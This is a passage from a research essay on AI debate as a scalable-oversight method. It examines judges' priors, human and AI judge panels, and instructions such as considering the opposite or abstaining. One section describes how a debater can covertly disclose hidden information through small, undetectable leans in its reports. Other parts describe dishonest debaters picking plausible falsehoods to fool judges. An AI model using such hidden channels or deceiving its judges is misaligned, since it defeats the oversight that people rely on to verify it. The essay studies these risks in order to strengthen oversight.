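More rounds help when the honest debater has more to say, as in the fire safeguards example, where five rounds made the wrong prior irrelevant. The evidence from experiments is mixed. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the opening statements, their judges did about as well as before. In the DeepMind training runs, however, the extra rebuttal made up for much of a weak judge's disadvantage. The judges in the code and logic tests may have needed only to learn where to look before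 they could check the claim themselves.

### Panels of judges

Replacing one judge with several looks like an obvious protection against a single person's prior. Whether it works depends on how often the judges are wrong and whether they are wrong about the same things. If each judge decides independently, the chance that a majority is right is:

| Each judge is right | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
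|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 71% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 29% |
| 13% of the time | 5% | 1% |

The last row uses the share of people who switched doors in Granberg and Brown's Monty Hall study. Voting strengthens the tendency judges already have, so a larger panel of newcomers would do worse. Judges who share a prior are right less than half the time on exactly the questions where that prior is wrong.

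Carro and colleagues tested panels with people and with AI models. The best results for people came from voting after a debate:

| Human panels | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion between one person and two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

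Only the gains in the two voting rows were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues calculated these votes afterwards from the answers of people who had judged debates alone or before a discussion, rather than running separate experiments. After a debate, 61.3% of individual verdicts in the combined data were right, so a simple majority vote added about one percentage point. The majority vote gained more from debate mostly because it started lower, as the majority was usually wrong before the debates.

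Weighting votes by confidence is more promising, because judges' confidence after a debate gave some indication of their accuracy. Judges who reported at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. But weighting may fail when the truth is counterintuitive and most people confidently reject it. The evidence also comes from a small number of groups.

The AI judges again had general beliefs in their instructions. In each panel of three, two judges had the true belief and one had the false belief, or the reverse. When all three were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority voting was right 50.5% of the time before debate and 53.8% after. Panels of seven reached 56.3%, which wasn't a significant improvement. If four of seven judges share a false belief and debate doesn't change it, they outvote the other three. Voudouris, Witte and Akata had predicted this kind of failure.

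Letting the AI judges talk to each other made them conform. Judges in the minority changed their answers far more often than judges in the majority, and copies of one model gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
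| Three judges drawn from different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges drawn from different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The difference between same-model and mixed panels was significant only for panels of seven. In same-model panels, minority judges with the right answer were more confident than those with the wrong one, yet they yielded to the majority more often. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong positions may have been more persuasive, or that judges assigned a false belief may have held to it more firmly.

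Requiring the three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels that started with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. But discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different demographic descriptions in their instructions, so it is unclear whether the models or the descriptions made the difference. The experiment didn't include voting by mixed panels, which would be the most natural way to combine judges whose errors differ.

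A panel of judges with different priors would be harder for a dishonest debater to fool, because a falsehood that fits one judge's prior may clash with another's. A debater that can choose its answer would look for falsehoods that most of the panel finds plausible. There would be fewer such falsehoods if the judges disagreed about the subject, but no choice of judges would help with a misconception that nearly everyone shares.

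### A correct verdict can leave the judge with other false beliefs

Even when the rules work and the judge reaches the right verdict, the winning debater may have influenced what the judge believes about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater usually has several honest ways to win and can choose among them for reasons of its own.

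They demonstrate this in a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination. One debater works through a long computation, reporting the probability of each next step. The opponent can challenge any report, and the judge tests a challenged report by sampling. Because sampling is never exact, the judge has to accept reports that are slightly off. A debater can use that tolerance to shift its reports in either direction, depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the question.

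Tiny leans add up over many reports. For illustration, suppose honest reports typically miss by five percentage points in either direction, and the debater leans one point upwards. The lean is almost impossible to detect in a single report. But the average of 100 honest reports typically misses by only half a point, so the lean starts to show. Holland and colleagues find that the information disclosed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while small leans don't affect who wins. Extra rounds help an honest debater overcome a prior, but they also let a debater disclose more information through small leans.

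One proposal is for the cross-examiner to also look for a persistent lean across several rounds. This narrows the range of leans that can escape notice but gives the judge more work. It also addresses only this kind of disclosure, in a formal model where reports are numbers.

In an ordinary debate, a debater can do something similar by choosing which true facts to mention. In the fire safeguards example, the honest debater could prove that the building is dangerous with either five inspection reports or five true stories about the owner ignoring complaints. The stories could also convince the judge that the owner is a criminal. If the next debate is about whether the owner broke the law, the judge would then start with a prior set by the honest debater's choice of evidence in the first.

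## Can instructions make a judge keep a sound prior and drop a biased one?

Experimenters can also tell the judge how to decide, which is cheaper than changing the rules for debaters. Four instructions are worth comparing:

- Ignore what you thought before.
- Write down your prior, then judge only how far the arguments should move you.
- Decide only if you are fully satisfied, and otherwise abstain.
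- Punish any claim shown to be misleading.

A good instruction would leave a calibrated judge's results alone and improve a biased judge's. As an illustration, take the earlier set of 100 questions, where the arguments point to the truth 60% of the time on half of them and 90% of the time on the other half. Two judges both start out 80% sure of the plausible answer. That answer is true on 80 of the calibrated judge's questions but on only 50 of the biased judge's. If both follow their instructions perfectly, they get these results:

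| Instruction | Calibrated judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 right | 70 right |
| Ignore what you thought before | 75 right | 75 right |
| Write down your prior and judge only the arguments, after which someone else supplies the correct prior | 85 right | 75 right |
| Decide only if the arguments alone make you 90% sure | 45 right, 5 wrong, 50 undecided | 45 right, 5 wrong, 50 undecided |

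The table leaves out the instruction to punish misleading claims because its effect depends on how often honest debaters make mistakes. Separating the prior from the arguments works best in theory, but real judges may not be able to do it.

### Ignoring what you thought before

Lawyers have argued about this instruction for decades. In *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* (1999), Posner wrote that a judge or juror should ideally start from 1-to-1 odds that the plaintiff or prosecutor has a good case. He thinks an open mind isn't enough, because a person's starting odds can decide a close case even if they update rationally on all the evidence.

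Posner would let jurors keep common-sense beliefs about evidence, such as that witnesses tend to shade their testimony to look good. A debate judge could similarly keep the belief that debaters leave out whatever hurts them, and set aside the sense that an answer sounds right. Some beliefs are harder to sort. For example, it is common sense that two rare diseases seldom strike one patient at once, but that belief also favours one side in a debate about a diagnosis.

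One of Posner's reasons is that lawyers have less incentive to search for evidence when a judge starts with strong opinions about a case, even accurate ones. The judge then gets less information, and the judge's opinions become less accurate.

He makes a similar point about a bus accident in which the only evidence is that company A owns 51% of the buses on the route and company B owns the rest. If courts always rule against A, B has little reason to be careful and will eventually cause more than half of the accidents, so relying on the statistic makes it inaccurate. A judge's prior can go wrong in the same way during training if debaters learn to give whatever answer it favours.

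Richard Friedman, in *A presumption of innocence, not of even odds* (2000), calls Posner's starting point of even odds a serious error. Someone who hears "Yesterday it literally rained cats and dogs" should give it low odds before hearing any evidence. Starting at even odds ignores what the listener already knows about the world merely because somebody has stated the claim.

Friedman also points out that equal odds depend on how the possible answers are divided. Suppose an urn holds red, powder blue and royal blue balls in unknown numbers. Equal odds give red a probability of one half if the choice is between red and blue, but one third if the two blues count separately. In a debate about a murder, "the butler did it" would start at 50% against "the butler is innocent" but at 33% against two other named suspects.

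Friedman's objection is weaker when a strong debater has chosen the falsehood to sound plausible.

Even if a judge should start at even odds, people may not be able to. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to disregard it didn't reliably remove the effect. Jurors seemed to comply better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

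Ignoring a prior is probably harder than ignoring one identified piece of evidence, as a juror must, because a prior draws on everything the judge knows about the subject. Giving jurors reasons helped, which suggests telling debate judges that a debater may have picked a falsehood because it sounds right. This is an extrapolation, since the participants were judging trials.

Irving and colleagues cite evidence that people can score higher on science tests when the instructions ask for what they know rather than what they believe. Experimenters could likewise ask a debate judge what the arguments have established, instead of which answer the judge believes.

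### Writing down the prior and weighing only the arguments

If the judge writes down a prior of 80%, other people can compare it with how often similar answers turn out true, and replace it if it is wrong. They can also see how much of the verdict came from the arguments.

A likelihood ratio test leaves out the prior. It accepts a hypothesis when the ratio exceeds a critical value and rejects it otherwise (Kaplow 2013). Legal writers have discussed such ratios mainly for expert evidence such as DNA tests. A DNA expert can say how much more probable a match is if the suspect left the sample than if someone else did, and leave everything else to the jury. In a debate, the judge supplies both the prior and the ratio, so one can affect the other.

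Suppose a judge assigns 80% to the plausible answer, then hears a case for its rival that warrants a likelihood ratio of 9 but records only 3 because the case seems contrived. If someone replaces the 80% with the correct even odds, the rival's probability becomes 75% instead of 90%. The correction removes the bias from the starting odds but leaves it in the ratio, where it is much harder to see. An experimenter could look for it by giving the same transcript to judges with opposite priors and comparing their ratios.

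Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, tested whether two instructions reduce this kind of bias. Students with strong views for or against the death penalty each read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. In an earlier experiment with this design, students on each side found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and said afterwards that their views had become more extreme.

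In the 1984 experiment, the researchers asked one group of students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence fairly. They asked a second group to consider at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. A third group got no instruction. The students asked to be fair were about as biased as those with no instruction, while considering the opposite result largely removed the bias. Considering the opposite also worked better than trying to be fair in a second experiment, which tested how people check their impressions of someone's personality.

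A likely explanation is that biased people already think they are being fair, so a request for fairness doesn't tell them what to change. Asking about the opposite result gives them a specific check. Irving and colleagues also cite a study in which people who were better at imagining alternative versions of a premise were less swayed by their beliefs when reasoning.

A debate judge could ask, "Would I accept this argument if it supported the other answer?" Asking this wouldn't stop a calibrated judge from using a sound prior, because it only affects how the judge reads the arguments. A biased judge would read them more accurately but would still need someone to correct the prior. However, the evidence comes from students reading research summaries, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

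Carro and colleagues had all their human judges state an answer and a confidence level before the debate, so the experiment can't show whether writing down a prior helps. Judges who started out less confident gained about 4 points more accuracy from debate than confident ones, but the difference wasn't significant.

### Deciding only when fully satisfied

In his 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, about debate research at New York University and Anthropic, Samuel Bowman said that a judge without a fully satisfactory reason to favor either side should answer 50-50. He accepts that many debates will go undecided, as long as the judges are right when they decide.

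In the NYU experiment with hidden stories, judges reached about 84% accuracy after several months of practice and were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions. They therefore had low confidence in more than half of their wrong answers. Under the rule, judges should not commit when their confidence is low. But Bowman worried that judges still made these confident mistakes after such an intensive effort.

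The rule to hold out for a satisfactory reason wasn't enough by itself. Judges in the consultancy version had the same rule but no opposing debater, and their accuracy was about 10 points lower.

The rule is also meant to help with arguments whose flaw nobody can find. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* calls undecided debates "graceful failures", because the judge doesn't have to choose a winner when neither side has made a clear case. In training, a 50-50 verdict gives neither debater a reward, so a debater can't win by confusing the judge.

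It matters whether the judge's prior can count towards being satisfied. Return to the calibrated judge's 100 questions, where the plausible answer is true on 80, and suppose the judge decides only when at least 90% sure. In an open debate, the results are:

| | The prior counts | Only the arguments count |
|---|---|---|
| Questions decided | 37 | 50 |
| Decisions that are right | 36 | 45 |
| Counterintuitive truths accepted | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
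| Wins minus losses for a debater who always tells the truth | 35 | 40 |
| Wins minus losses for a debater who always gives the plausible answer | 37 | 24 |

A judge who weighs the prior along with the arguments gets almost every decision right but never accepts a counterintuitive truth. Even strong arguments for such a truth leave this judge only 69% sure of it. This judge also slightly rewards the debater who always gives the plausible answer. A judge who weighs only the arguments makes a few more mistakes but clearly rewards telling the truth.

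Carro and colleagues calculated how accurate their human judges would have been if the less confident ones had abstained. Accuracy after a debate was 61.3% with no cutoff, 74.0% among judges who reported at least 75 out of 100 confidence, and 75.0% among those who reported at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts met the cutoff of 85. That is fewer than 100 verdicts, so the true accuracy could easily be several points higher or lower. About 56% of the verdicts below that cutoff were right. The researchers applied the cutoffs after collecting the verdicts, so this doesn't show what judges would do if told to abstain when unsure.

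A confidence cutoff also won't reliably remove verdicts that come from a false prior. Judges who read a debate alone or questioned a consultant gave these answers afterwards:

| Format | Judge's general belief | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 66 | 70% |
| Debate | False | 70 | 44% |
| Consultancy | True | 73 | 58% |
| Consultancy | False | 74 | 34% |

In both formats, judges with a false general belief were slightly more confident than those with a true one, and much less accurate. In a larger sample of 216 debate judges, those with true beliefs were more confident, averaging 69 compared with 66 for those with false beliefs. Consultancy raised confidence from 57 to 73 without improving accuracy, so a confidence cutoff would keep many wrong verdicts in that format.

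### Who has to prove their case?

Some decisions can't wait, so undecided debates may need a default answer. A natural rule, that the simple answer stands unless the complicated one is proven, restores the bias the judge was supposed to set aside, because it puts the burden of proof on the complicated answer.

Suppose the judge of the 100 questions starts at even odds but accepts the less plausible answer only if the arguments favour it by at least 9 to 1. This judge gives the same 100 verdicts as one who starts at 4 to 1 for the plausible answer and follows Bayes' rule. Both are right on 85 questions if the plausible answer is true on 80, and on 70 if it is true on 50. In general, requiring a likelihood ratio above 4 in favour of an answer before accepting it gives the same verdicts as starting at 4 to 1 against it.

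*On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) proves that if a juror wouldn't convict without testimony but would convict after hearing some collection of it, the juror's decisions can always be described as those of someone who applies Bayes' rule and convicts above a threshold, in Posner's sense. Verdicts alone may therefore not show whether a judge obeyed an instruction to start at even odds, since a judge with a different prior and a different threshold can reach the same verdicts. The judge would have to report a likelihood ratio as well.

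A prior and a burden of proof can also combine to make a judge require much stronger evidence. A judge who starts at 4 to 1 against the complicated answer, and accepts it only at 4 to 1 in favour, needs a likelihood ratio of 16. *Reasonable doubt and the presumption of innocence* (1999) similarly argues that a Bayesian juror who follows the law would virtually never reach a guilty verdict. For illustration, a juror who starts at 1 in 1,000 and convicts only at 95% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 19,000.

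The philosopher Larry Laudan argues in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior* (2013) that the presumption of innocence does not tell jurors to start with a low probability of guilt. On this reading, jurors can demand strong proof without starting out sure that the defendant is innocent. Courts have a reason to favour one side, since convicting an innocent person is usually considered worse than acquitting a guilty one. The judge of a debate about which answer is true usually has no such reason to favour the simpler answer.

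A judge who requires a complicated answer to be highly probable should also check how probable its rival is. Posner describes a plaintiff who must prove both that someone hit him and that this person worked for the defendant. If the claims are independent and a jury gives them 60% and 70% chances, the chance that both are true is only 42%. But the defendant's account might be even less likely. Posner says the plaintiff should still lose if his story has a 42% chance, the defendant's has 30%, and some other story accounts for the rest. In a debate where one of the two answers must be true, the same 42-to-30 odds would give the plaintiff's account a 58% chance.

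Debaters can also argue that the question should stay undecided. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise, every debater could avoid losing by pleading ignorance. In a debate over the best holiday destination, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that isn't offset by a comparable advantage of Alaska. Irving and colleagues warn that researchers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but might not notice if they did so too rarely.

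### Punishing misleading claims

Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to penalize a debater for a misleading claim once the opponent exposes it, even if the verdict then doesn't answer the original question. A single exposed flaw is enough for the penalty, however many other arguments the debater has made.

This differs from competitive debating, where debaters lose credit if they fail to answer every point. An AI debate examines only a small part of the possible argument, so a debater who could move on from a refuted point might never lose. In the holiday example, if Alice responds to Bob's suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bali was enough to beat her original answer, Alaska.

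The rule can help a judge whose bias would otherwise lead them to forgive a flaw in the more plausible case. Irving and colleagues expect that judges may find the rule unintuitive. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker point was misleading, a judge may still want to believe the convincing one.

But the rule can also penalize an honest debater for a small mistake. Suppose the debater makes a minor factual mistake in 1% of statements. Then about 5% of debates contain a mistake if the true answer takes 5 statements to defend, and about 33% do if it takes 40. Counterintuitive truths often need longer explanations, so the rule can work against them much as a burden of proof does.

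A mistake should usually count as evidence rather than decide the debate. If honest debaters are caught in a mistake in 14% of debates and dishonest ones in 70%, a caught mistake has a likelihood ratio of 5 against the speaker. A judge who was 80% sure of that speaker's answer should then be about 44% sure. Treating the mistake as decisive would make a calibrated judge less accurate.

The judge could ignore errors that don't affect the conclusion, but a biased judge may decide which errors matter based on the answer they prefer. Debaters also have a reason to exaggerate small errors, as the critics did in the DeepMind training runs when they nitpicked the wording of problems.

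Irving and colleagues suggest that when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, debaters should state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the speaker overstated their confidence in it. For example, a debater who says a fire alarm is 70% likely to be broken hasn't necessarily misled anyone if the alarm works. But one wrong claim can't show that the debater should have said 50%, so the judge would need to see a longer record. They want experiments on such debates, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Their 2018 paper doesn't test the punishment rule on human judges.

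### What AI judges do with instructions

Carro and colleagues gave their AI judges several of these instructions at once. They told each judge to speak from an assigned belief throughout. After the debate, they repeated its first answer in a prompt and told the judge to take that belief into account, relying only on the belief and the arguments and not on general knowledge. The judge could change its view for strong enough reasons, but the prompt didn't specify how strong.

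The AI judges were better than jurors at setting aside what they knew, since instructing Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief cut its accuracy before the debate from 85% to 13%. But the instructions conflict, because they ask the judge both to hold a view and to revise it. An AI judge that obeys an instruction to believe something may therefore be a poor model of a person who really believes it.

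An instruction about which evidence to trust avoids the conflict between keeping a sound prior and dropping a biased one. In Anthropic's 2023 experiments, debaters quoted from a text the judge couldn't see, and software checked the quotes. The judge was instructed to trust only the verified quotes. The experiments didn't test a judge without this instruction, so its effect is unknown, but it gave the judge no reason to favour either answer.

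Training may work where instructions fail. In the Anthropic study, the judge trained on questions with known answers while the debaters trained against it. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. The second judge gained no better prior for new questions, so the first probably improved by reading the arguments better.

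Bowman expects that careful people can eventually learn not to fall for a fallacy if someone points it out often enough. He also says there is little evidence on whether some blind spots would survive any amount of training, and that nobody should rely on debate if such blind spots exist.
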